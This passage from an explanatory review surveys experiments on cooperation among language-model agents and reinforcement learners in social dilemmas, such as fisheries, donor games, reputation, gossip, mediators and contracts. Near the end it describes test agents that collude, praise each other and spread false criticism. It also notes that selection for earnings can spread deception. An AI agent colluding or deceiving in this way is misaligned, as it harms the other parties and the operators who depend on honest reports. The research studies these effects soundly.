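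If all these assumptions hold, the proof shows that play will be close to some equilibrium of the repeated game, but that equilibrium could be permanent mutual defection. Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, in five kinds of game, match the theory. The planning agent in those simulations followed a procedure for inferring the opponent's strategy and comparing future plans, so the same model may behave differently with an ordinary prompt.

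The experiments by Huynh and colleagues and by Han and colleagues give reasons to doubt that ordinary prompts produce such agents. A model that correctly names the more profitable plan and then ignores it is not approaching a best reply, and one whose moves depend mainly on its own last move makes little use of what it could learn about its partner. But these results do not refute the theorem, because both experiments lasted only ten rounds and the theorem concerns what happens eventually.

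### Which effects recur

The models differed in every one of these experiments, but a model's tendency to cooperate in one game carried over only partly to others. Three of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It was forgiving in the basic prisoner's dilemma and contributed more to the public good than any other model, but it lost most of its cooperation in the trust game once it could see ten past rounds.

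Telling an agent to care only about its own payoff reduced cooperation in two quite different games: for three of five models in the prisoner's dilemma, and for most models in the disaster game at zero risk. This is among the better-supported effects, although the instruction had little effect on Grok. There is no comparable evidence for character labels such as "selfish".

Evidence that reasoning can undermine cooperation comes from multiple research groups and kinds of comparison, but mainly from small or older models. The evidence that long histories harm cooperation comes largely from *The Memory Curse*. That paper cites a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which very long memories also reduced cooperation among people.

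Several models also responded weakly to the stated odds. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B played the same way whether the game had a 1% or a 50% chance of ending each round, and four of the five models in the disaster game paid about the same at 10% risk as at 90%. Yet a change of units, which should not matter, moved Grok's cooperation by 64 percentage points. An operator who changes the incentives therefore cannot assume that agents will respond as the arithmetic predicts, and needs to test the specific model at the values it will face.

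## What happens when agents adapt to whatever earns most?

The language models in the previous section did not learn from one game to the next. Agents in use may change, because their owners can train them on the rewards they collect, or drop those that earn little and copy those that earn more. Both methods favour whatever behaviour earns most, and in a social dilemma the selfish action usually earns more in the short run. Adaptation still produced cooperation in some experiments, and whether it did depended largely on how the other players treated a free-rider.

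### Why separate learners drift towards defection

Suppose two reinforcement learners run the delivery firms from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each tries both actions, keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and increasingly chooses the one with the higher estimate. If B's agent shares lorry space in a fraction p of weeks, A's agent averages 3p when it shares and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p when it holds back. Holding back averages 1 + p more, whatever p is. B's agent faces the same payoffs, so both learn to hold back and each ends up with about 1 a week.

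A's earnings fall because B's agent learns to hold back, but A's agent has no way to connect that change with its own behaviour. It learns only that both actions now earn less and that holding back still earns more than the other. Researchers call such agents independent learners because each treats the others as part of its surroundings.

Memory doesn't easily solve the problem. An agent that sees the last round could in principle learn tit-for-tat, since it can keep separate estimates for what happens after cooperation and after defection. But early in training its partner tries actions at random, so cooperating now doesn't improve the next round, and both agents first learn that defection earns more.

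### When cooperation is a skill

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two options. Outside the laboratory, cooperating usually takes a long series of actions, which the agent also has to learn to carry out. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues named games of this kind "sequential social dilemmas" and built two of them in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

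In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. A hit earns nothing in itself, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated frequent firing as defection. Each agent used a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and adjusted the estimate after each move:

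Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ ranges over the actions available in it. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ is the discount factor. The formula has no term for the partner, so these were independent learners in the sense above.

After 40 million steps, the agents fired at each other often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. Where apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. When apples reappear faster than one agent can collect them, removing the rival brings no extra apples, so there is hardly a dilemma. Independent learners therefore do not always defect, but the peaceful agents here had not learned to reward each other's restraint.

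Agents with a higher discount factor, which care more about the future, defected more readily in both games. This is surprising because, in the theory of repeated games, caring more about the future makes cooperation easier. A long horizon supports cooperation when defection leads to later losses, as it does against grim trigger. In Gathering, however, the gain from defection came later, because an agent has to stop collecting apples and take aim before it can have them to itself.

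In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both wolves are close by. Agents with larger neural networks hunted together more in Wolfpack but fired more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks helping with whichever behaviour is harder to learn, which is coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack and hitting a moving target in Gathering. When they played trained cooperators and defectors against each other and tabulated the rewards, they found prisoner's dilemmas in both games. The same change in the agent can therefore increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in another, even when both games have the same kind of payoff table.

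Researchers still use games of this type. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a set of them to run faster, because training agents in the older versions takes a lot of computing.

### Penalties for earning less or more than others

If the rewards of the game teach agents to defect, a builder can train them on something else. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. Agent i, in a group of N, trains on its own reward r_i minus two penalties:

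U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The sums run over all the other agents j. The first penalty grows with how far others are ahead, and the second with how far they are behind. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which gives envy a hundred times the weight of guilt. The four agents in the first section earned 10, 10, 10 and 30. With these weights, each agent on 10 would train on a reward of 10 − (5/3 × 20), or about −23, and the agent on 30 would train on 30 − (0.05/3 × 60) = 29.

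Hughes and colleagues compared agents' running totals of rewards, with older rewards gradually fading. Rewards in a long game arrive at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make an agent envious whenever a neighbour picked up an apple.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. The river starts too dirty for any apples to grow. In Harvest, an apple regrows only if there are others nearby. The chance per step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary learners did badly in both games.

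| Added penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For earning more than others ("guilt") | Large improvement, if most of the group has the penalty | Small improvement when all five have it |
| For earning less than others ("envy") | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one of the five has it |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, because that creates apples for the others. Two of the five agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't steer agents toward cleaning, because a fine hurts an agent that isn't cleaning but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

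In Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples unpicked, and fines discourage picking at the moment it happens. The formula makes fining worthwhile for an envious agent. With α = 5 and five players, an agent that gives up 1 reward to fine a neighbour who is 50 ahead closes the gap by 49 and reduces its envy penalty by about 61. Each fine is bad for the group, however, because it destroys 51 apples' worth of reward. The agents kept the apples growing but lost a huge part of what they gained to fines.

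When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. Immediate penalties help because the harm overpicking does to everyone comes much later, and a learner struggles to trace a bad harvest back to what it did hundreds of steps earlier.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish agent can live off the guilty agents' cleaning. Guilty agents also train on U but collect r, so if an owner kept only the agents that brought in the most apples, the guilty ones might be discarded first.

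### Learning how partners will react

Another approach keeps an agent's goal the same but improves its model of the other players. An independent learner estimates what an action earns given how its partners behave now. A partner-aware learner also estimates how the action will change what they do or learn next. In the delivery game, when deciding whether to hold back, it would count the loss from B's agent learning to do the same.

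A well-known method of this kind is *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster and colleagues, 2018). In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) object that such methods assume an agent can read its partners' internal parameters, which one firm's agent could hardly do with a competitor's agent. Their method uses observed behaviour instead, and they apply it to a donor game with gossip. A donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. The recipient then rates the donor, also from 0 to 1, and later donors see the ratings.

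Generosity is hard to learn because a gift benefits the giver only indirectly. The gift affects the giver's rating, which affects its reputation and therefore how much other agents give it later. Suppose the donor loses the face value of a gift and the recipient gains three times that amount. A donor that gives 0.1 more loses 0.1 immediately. If its reputation rises enough for each of the next four donors to give it 0.02 more, it gains 4 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.24, for a net gain of 0.14. Standard learning methods have to learn this from total rewards, in which the effect of any one gift is barely detectable.

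Lin and colleagues' agent first watches the others and fits a model of how each one gives and rates. It then replays recorded sequences of meetings inside these models and calculates, step by step, how a small change in its own behaviour would alter its total reward. It adjusts its behaviour in the direction that raises the reward, returns to the real game and repeats the process. Its reward is its own earnings, with no bonus for being fair or well regarded.

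In the main test, the agent played with one partner that never gave and one that gave more when both parties had good reputations. It learned whom to give to and how to rate them, and earned 99% of a benchmark based on full cooperation. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, two standard learners settled on giving almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once, so that only reputation linked one meeting to the next, the agent's score fell to 79%. It still chose carefully whom to give to, but it gave everyone the same rating.

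These partners followed fixed rules. The experiment shows that a selfish learner can join a community that already rewards good behaviour, which is much easier than creating one. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), in which learners with public reputations needed either some agents with fixed strategies or an additional internal reward to reach cooperation from scratch. The new method also did not make the agent inherently cooperative, since in a prisoner's dilemma against partners that followed an established reputation rule, it learned to exploit those in good standing for the payoff of 5.

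### Twelve agents, ten generations

Selection can change a population even if no agent in it learns anything. The best-known experiment of this kind with language models is by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. It uses the donor game and works like this:

1. Twelve copies of one model read the rules, and each writes a strategy in a sentence. Each starts with 10 units of a resource.
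2. In every round, the software pairs them up. One agent in each pair is the donor and gives away as much as it likes, and the recipient gets double that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, and nobody meets the same partner twice.
3. Before giving, the donor sees what the recipient gave the last time it was a donor, what the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.
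4. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive. Since whoever receives in the last round has an advantage, each generation plays the game twice with the roles reversed, and the average counts.
5. Six new agents join. They read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions. The cycle runs for 10 generations.

The agents do not know how many rounds there will be, so they can't plan to keep everything in the last one. Vallinder and Hughes ran the whole sequence five times with each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

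Wealth in this game compounds, so modest differences in generosity lead to very large differences in final resources. Everyone finishes with 10 units if nobody ever gives, while the average is 30,720 if every donor always gives everything. In a shorter version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot final resources on axes that run to 6,000 for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

On average, only the Claude societies improved over the generations. GPT-4o's declined in all five runs, though they started so low that the absolute change was tiny. Some Gemini societies rose for a while and then crashed. Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity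 is bound to end in mutual defection. The figures fit this explanation, but with only five runs, the gap of three percentage points between the best failure and the worst success could easily be luck.

### Why generous agents sometimes survived

Giving makes an agent poorer, and only the richest half survive, so whether generosity spreads depends on how the next donor reacts. Suppose agents X and Y each hold 100 units. X gives away half and Y gives away a fifth, and each then meets a donor that also holds 100.

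- If donors match the share that the recipient last gave, X receives 100 and finishes with 150. Y receives 40 and finishes with 120.
- If donors give everyone 35%, both receive 70. X finishes with 120 and Y with 150.

Selection keeps X in the first society and Y in the second. In general, a donor who gives one extra unit gets back twice whatever that unit adds to the next gift they receive, so giving more leaves them better off only if the next donor responds with more than half a unit extra. Vallinder and Hughes cite a classic result on indirect reciprocity that has the same form. Refusing to help recipients with a bad record keeps free-riders out if q × b is greater than c, where c is what the donor gives up, b is what the recipient gains, and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. When gifts are doubled, b is twice c, so q has to be above one half.

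Vallinder and Hughes's example strategies fit this account. Three Claude strategies from the first generation take the average of the three gifts the donor can see, so the recipient's own gift counts for a third. Three from the tenth generation give that gift a weight of 76%, 85% or 90%. GPT-4o's examples from the tenth generation open with gifts of 6% or less. In Claude's best run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run.

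But selection may not fully explain the change. New agents don't copy the survivors exactly. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy it reads more generous, its societies will become more generous even if selection has no effect. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say that testing it would require placing new agents in an unchanging population, which they did not do.

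A shorter record weakened cooperation. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, and not whom it had gone to, Claude's societies improved less and Gemini's stopped improving. One reason may be that a donor who refuses to help a free-rider then looks like a free-rider itself, whereas a longer record lets the next donor tell the two apart. A longer record also gives donors an idea of how generous the society is overall, which could also explain the result. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

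Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to take away twice as much. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up considerably poorer. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect. Claude's societies became richer on average, but their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in 7,200 (six pairs, 12 rounds, two games per generation, 10 generations and five runs). So few punishments can hardly have produced the gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt warned agents about it, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the gain could plausibly be due to chance.

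All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Each society also consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude's generous strategies would have fared among GPT-4o agents.

### Copying the neighbours at a lake

In the donor game, newcomers read the strategies of successful agents, but often an agent can see only that another is doing well. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a fishing village of 10 agents. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, from 0 to 1, and needs a certain amount of fish every day to stay alive. Nobody tells the agents how effort turns into fish or how fast the lake recovers. They see how hard the others fish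 and how much wealth each has accumulated, and can punish a neighbour by reducing its wealth. After each round, they propose rules for the village and vote on them.

The lake holds up to 300 fish, and the population grows fastest when the lake is half full. At that level it can replace 45 fish a round in the rich version and 15 in the harsh one, or 4.5 and 1.5 per villager. A run ends when the fish run out, the first villager starves, or 50 rounds have passed. Gupta and colleagues ran each condition ten times with each of seven models.

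Gupta and colleagues first tried the design on simple programs that follow fixed formulas. When a program meets a neighbour, it copies the neighbour's effort and view of a fair catch with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−δ × gap)), where gap is the neighbour's wealth minus the program's own and δ sets how strongly wealth counts. With δ = 1, it copies a neighbour who is 2 ahead 88% of the time, and one who is 2 behind 12% of the time. Copying richer neighbours did not preserve restraint without punishment. When the researchers switched off punishment after round 15, cooperation declined and the lake emptied sooner.

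The language models copied more loosely, by reading about their neighbours' results and interpreting them. To find out what helped, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the design for three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Villages lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither imitation nor voting, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. When prompts started villagers off as selfish (for example, "Take as much as you can before others do"), villages with voting alone lasted 38.2 rounds, and voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and imitation together.

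This is probably because the richest villager on any given day is often the one who has been overfishing. Its neighbours see the wealth immediately, but the damage to the lake comes later and affects everyone. Imitation did better in some villages that began with unselfish agents, where the successful neighbours were more likely to be fishing sustainably.

The models also differed a great deal. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. In one pair of examples, DeepSeek-R1's village lowered its target effort from 1.0 to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's took until round 30 to reach 0.6. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation, though, because a death from starvation counts as a collapse, just as an empty lake does. Some initially unselfish villages of smaller models fished so little in the rich lake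 that somebody starved.

### Who pays for the punishing?

Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable only if someone carries it out. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem with eight agents who eat out in two groups and split the bill. Suppose four diners share a table, and the better meal costs 10 more but is worth only 5 more to the person eating it. A diner who orders it adds 2.5 to their own share of the bill, so they gain 2.5. If all four order it, each pays 10 more for a meal worth only 5 more, so each is 5 worse off.

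The agents' prompts assigned them one of four strategies from an older mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

- The cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and scolds those who don't.
- The easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never scolds.
- The reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody scolds it, and cooperates from then on.
- The moralist orders the cheap meal and scolds both free-riders and anyone who fails to scold when they should.

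Scolding lowers the scolder's payoff and usually lowers the target's by more. After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with a randomly chosen agent's and may copy that agent's strategy, using the same kind of formula as the programs at the lake.

In the example above, the expensive meal becomes a bad choice if a scolding lowers its target's payoff by more than 2.5. But the easy-going cooperator benefits from the scolding without giving up any payoff to scold others. As long as there are free-riders to scold, it earns more than the cooperator-punisher, and imitators will copy it. Once easy-going cooperators are common, free-riding is safe again. Boyd and Richerson's answer was the moralist, a strategy that lowers the payoff of those who leave the scolding to others.

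Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents followed their assigned strategies and that punishment reinforced cooperation across different starting mixes of strategies. They call the study preliminary, and the set-up favoured this result. All four strategies either cooperate from the start or do so permanently after one scolding, so no agent was a committed free-rider. The instruction to punish also came from the prompts, so the experiment shows that a punishing norm can persist but not whether agents would invent one.

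### When the best earners are cooperators

Selection for earnings favours cooperators in some populations and defectors in others. When a constant defector joins agents who always cooperate, imitators copy the defector, as the first section showed. When it joins tit-for-tat players with a 0.9 chance of another round, it earns less than half as much as they do, so imitators copy the tit-for-tat players.

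Consider a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors who meet at random. With a 0.9 chance of another round, tit-for-tat earns more on average once it makes up about 6% of the population, so selection can spread it from a very small start. With a 0.6 chance, it must make up more than half of the population, and below that share selection removes it. If Vallinder and Hughes are right about a threshold in the first generation's gifts, that threshold would work in much the same way.

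The disaster game in the previous section had no comparable protection, and imitation within a group of six favoured Qwen, which paid less than its partners.

Selection for earnings therefore tends to strengthen a norm that already makes free-riders earn less, and to remove cooperators where no such norm exists. It doesn't reliably create the norm, which in these experiments came from Claude's opening generosity, the villagers' votes, or strategies that the researchers wrote into the prompts. Before replacing its lowest earners, an operator would do well to add a free-rider to the current group and check whether it ends up among them. Even if it does, the group may not be one the operator wants, because whatever earns most will spread, including deception or, among sellers, high prices.

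## Which rules and institutions keep cooperation going?

Selection rarely creates a norm against free-riding, so a designer who wants cooperation to last can add an institution, meaning a rule or body that changes what agents know, what they may do or what they earn. Researchers have tried discussions, public records, mediators, contracts and votes. Some make defection less profitable, while others only help agents agree on a plan, and this difference explains much about when they work.

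### Five fishermen and a lake

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, the software reveals every catch, and the agents discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

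The group can take 50 tons of fish a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for each agent to take 12 tons in the third month.

A single overfisher can still come out ahead. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake grows back to only 80 tons. To refill it, the group has to limit next month's catch to 30 tons, or 6 each. The overfisher gains 10 tons and then loses 4, while each of the others just loses 4.

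Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on this game and five times on each of two equivalent ones, about a shared pasture and a polluted river. Of the 13 models in their main comparison, only five ever kept the resource from collapsing for 12 months. GPT-4o did so in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Most of the others usually destroyed the resource in the first month. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

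Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models failed to predict what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They borrowed the question "What if everybody does that?" from moral philosophy and told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted about four months longer on average.

The sentence also gave the models the safe limit, already calculated, so it may have helped them with the arithmetic more than with the ethics. When the models had to choose a catch without a group, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. In a later reproduction, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven et al. (2025) found that explicit limits helped older models a good deal and that newer models depended on them less.

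Later models do better, but not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a new version of the fishery. With no rules beyond the game itself, 29 of 40 groups were still fishing after 12 rounds, and in 21 of those nobody had starved. This success rate is not directly comparable with that of the 2024 models, because Rehm used only the fishery, where the 2024 models had done best, and required each agent to catch a minimum amount to survive.

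### What talking can and cannot fix

Piatti and colleagues also removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived most often. Overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

Talk can help even though nothing stops an agent from agreeing to a limit and then ignoring it, as the delivery firms from the first section show. Suppose each agent chooses between grim trigger and constant defection, with a 0.9 chance of another week. Two grim-trigger agents can expect 30 each and two defectors 10 each. If they choose differently, the defector gets 14 and its partner 9. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other. Although a single week is a dilemma, choosing between these two long-run strategies is a coordination problem, and agents can use messages to tell each other which one they intend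 to play.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, and otherwise do better catching a hare alone. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt together. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each model could send a single word beforehand. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

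Talk raised contributions but lowered average payoffs when agents could gain by free-riding. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a four-player public goods game with punishment. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4 of it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what players had, but average payoffs fell from 184 tokens to 128, because agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, a player gets back the whole token and so has no reason to free-ride. In that version, contributions reached 100% with messages, and average payoffs rose from 458 to 480. These results fit the view of Tewolde and colleagues, who left cheap talk out of their comparison of remedies because defection remains the better choice in a one-off dilemma however much the players talk.

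Madmoun and Lahlou compared messages with training on games of increasing difficulty. Before the ten-round public goods game, agents played two kinds of prisoner's dilemma and a shorter public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the record of play and added it to the agents' prompts, without changing the models' parameters.

| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff (tokens) |
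|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One short public goods game, with a lesson | 199.0 |
| All the exercises in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All the exercises in graded order, with lessons | 153.6 |
| All the exercises in graded order, with bland advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full course cut payoffs by 27.4%. The last row shows that the lessons caused the loss, since agents that played the same exercises and then read advice such as "Consider your options carefully" earned more than agents with no preparation. The early exercises lasted three rounds or fewer, and their lessons taught that defection wins. Agents applied this to a longer game, where it was no longer true. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a course that starts with exercises that reward cooperation, or one with lessons written by people, so the result may not apply to all such courses.

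Another easy remedy is to tell agents that they are on good terms. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) added descriptions to the GovSim prompts of four models, stating how much the agents liked one another, trusted one another's statements or let others' proposals influence them. In groups of three, agents told they were on good terms managed the lake clearly better than agents told they were on bad terms in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relationship.

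A designer would usually choose between describing good relationships and describing none, and the benefit of describing good ones over none was much less certain. In groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B often improved, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes did worse. The result also depended on which agents the prompt connected. When the prompt described Llama agents as welcoming one another's influence, their score rose by 41 points if the relationships formed a chain and by 0.3 if they formed a tree, although every agent could talk to every other in both cases. Even describing all relationships as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and relationship in groups of three. Such descriptions don't change the payoffs, so they cannot protect an agent from a partner that ignores them.

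### Four ways to make defection less profitable

Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of institution that do change what a selfish agent should do:

- Repetition keeps the same players together, as with the delivery firms.
- A reputation record follows players who change partners every round. Each player sees what its new partner did in the last three rounds, so an agent that defects may lose the cooperation of strangers. In a fuller version, players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
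- A mediator chooses moves for any player that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the delivery firms' mediator shares lorry space if both agents delegate and holds back if only one does. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If B acts alone, A earns the same by delegating as by holding back.
- A contract moves payoffs between players according to what they do. Suppose a firm that holds back while the other shares has to pay it 3. The firm that holds back then keeps 2 instead of 5, and the firm that shares ends with 3 instead of 0. Sharing is now the better choice whatever the other firm does.

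Repetition and reputation sustain cooperation only if another round is likely enough, whereas a mediator or contract can make it worthwhile even when agents meet only once. Here, every agent proposed a design for the mediator or contract, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

Six models, matched in every possible combination, played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. The table gives their average payoffs, rescaled so that a player earns 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

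| Institution | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
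| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

In single-round games with no institution, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, and the others took advantage of it, which gave it a negative score.

In theory, each institution can support full cooperation, so the large differences in results reflect how well the models used them. GPT-4o did badly with mediators because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes identified delegating as the better choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts worked more reliably because one good proposal was usually enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other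 players did. Good contracts were harder for the models to write in the trust game, where the two players have different roles.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to whichever model earns the most. Average scores rose to about 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any institution. This agrees with the evidence on selection in the previous section.

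### Why new partners weaken cooperation

The average score was 0.59 when partners stayed together but only 0.32 when they changed every round, even though each agent could see its new partner's record. An agent with a fixed partner knows when that partner has defected and can retaliate directly. If partners change, punishment depends on strangers, who must each read the record, judge it correctly and be willing to act on it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a few defectors may be enough to spoil relations for everyone.

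The models also misused the records. They defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as an agent enforcing a norm might. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A good record therefore brought little benefit, and an agent that expects no reward for cooperating has no selfish reason to do it. Many agents also had no good record to show, because all the models except Gemini defected at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

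A longer record had helped Claude's societies in the donor game, but here the fuller record lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. The models may have had trouble interpreting a long list of other agents' moves.

### When gossip works

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gave agents messages about each other's past behavior, which are easier to interpret than a list of moves. In its donor game, no pair meets twice. After each meeting, the recipient sends the whole group a message about what the donor did, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors can read all the messages before deciding whether to give.

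Agents alternate between giving and receiving. A donor that gives loses c now. If gossip about the gift leads the next donor to help it, it gains b one round later, which is worth γ × b today, where γ is the discount factor. Giving is worthwhile if γ × b is at least c, or if γ is at least c/b. For example, if the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, γ must be at least 0.25. As in other repeated games, there must also be no known last round. Even when both conditions hold, an agent gains nothing by giving if the others ignore the gossip.

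Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave at all, GPT-4o Mini gave in 36% of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8%. With gossip and a discount factor of 0.99, every model gave much more:

| Model | Gave without gossip | Gave with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
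| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure averages five runs, and the three lowest in the last column varied a lot between runs. When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly stopped giving even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some of the other models kept giving.

Gossip is useful only if it reflects what agents did, so the researchers added agents that tried to exploit the others. One newcomer always refused to give and never sent a message. The others gave to it less and less as reports of its behaviour spread. In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more on average than the two conspirators, partly because they checked messages against their own experience.

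Cooperation fell sharply when agents could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a full message, unless the prompt defined which number meant good behaviour. Even with that definition, several models did worse than with full messages. This suggests that gossip succeeded where the bare records in the previous comparison largely failed partly because agents could learn from the messages how to judge what happened. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. The gossip groups played a simpler game with a stronger weight on the future, and each group ran on a single model, whereas the records were shared among six different models.

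### Who enforces a contract, and who gains from it?

Contracts and mediators had the best results in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, but they also rely on the strongest assumptions. The experimenters' software made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, without error or expense. Two companies' agents dealing directly with each other have no such software. If one company's agent can hold back and then refuse to pay, nothing enforces the contract.

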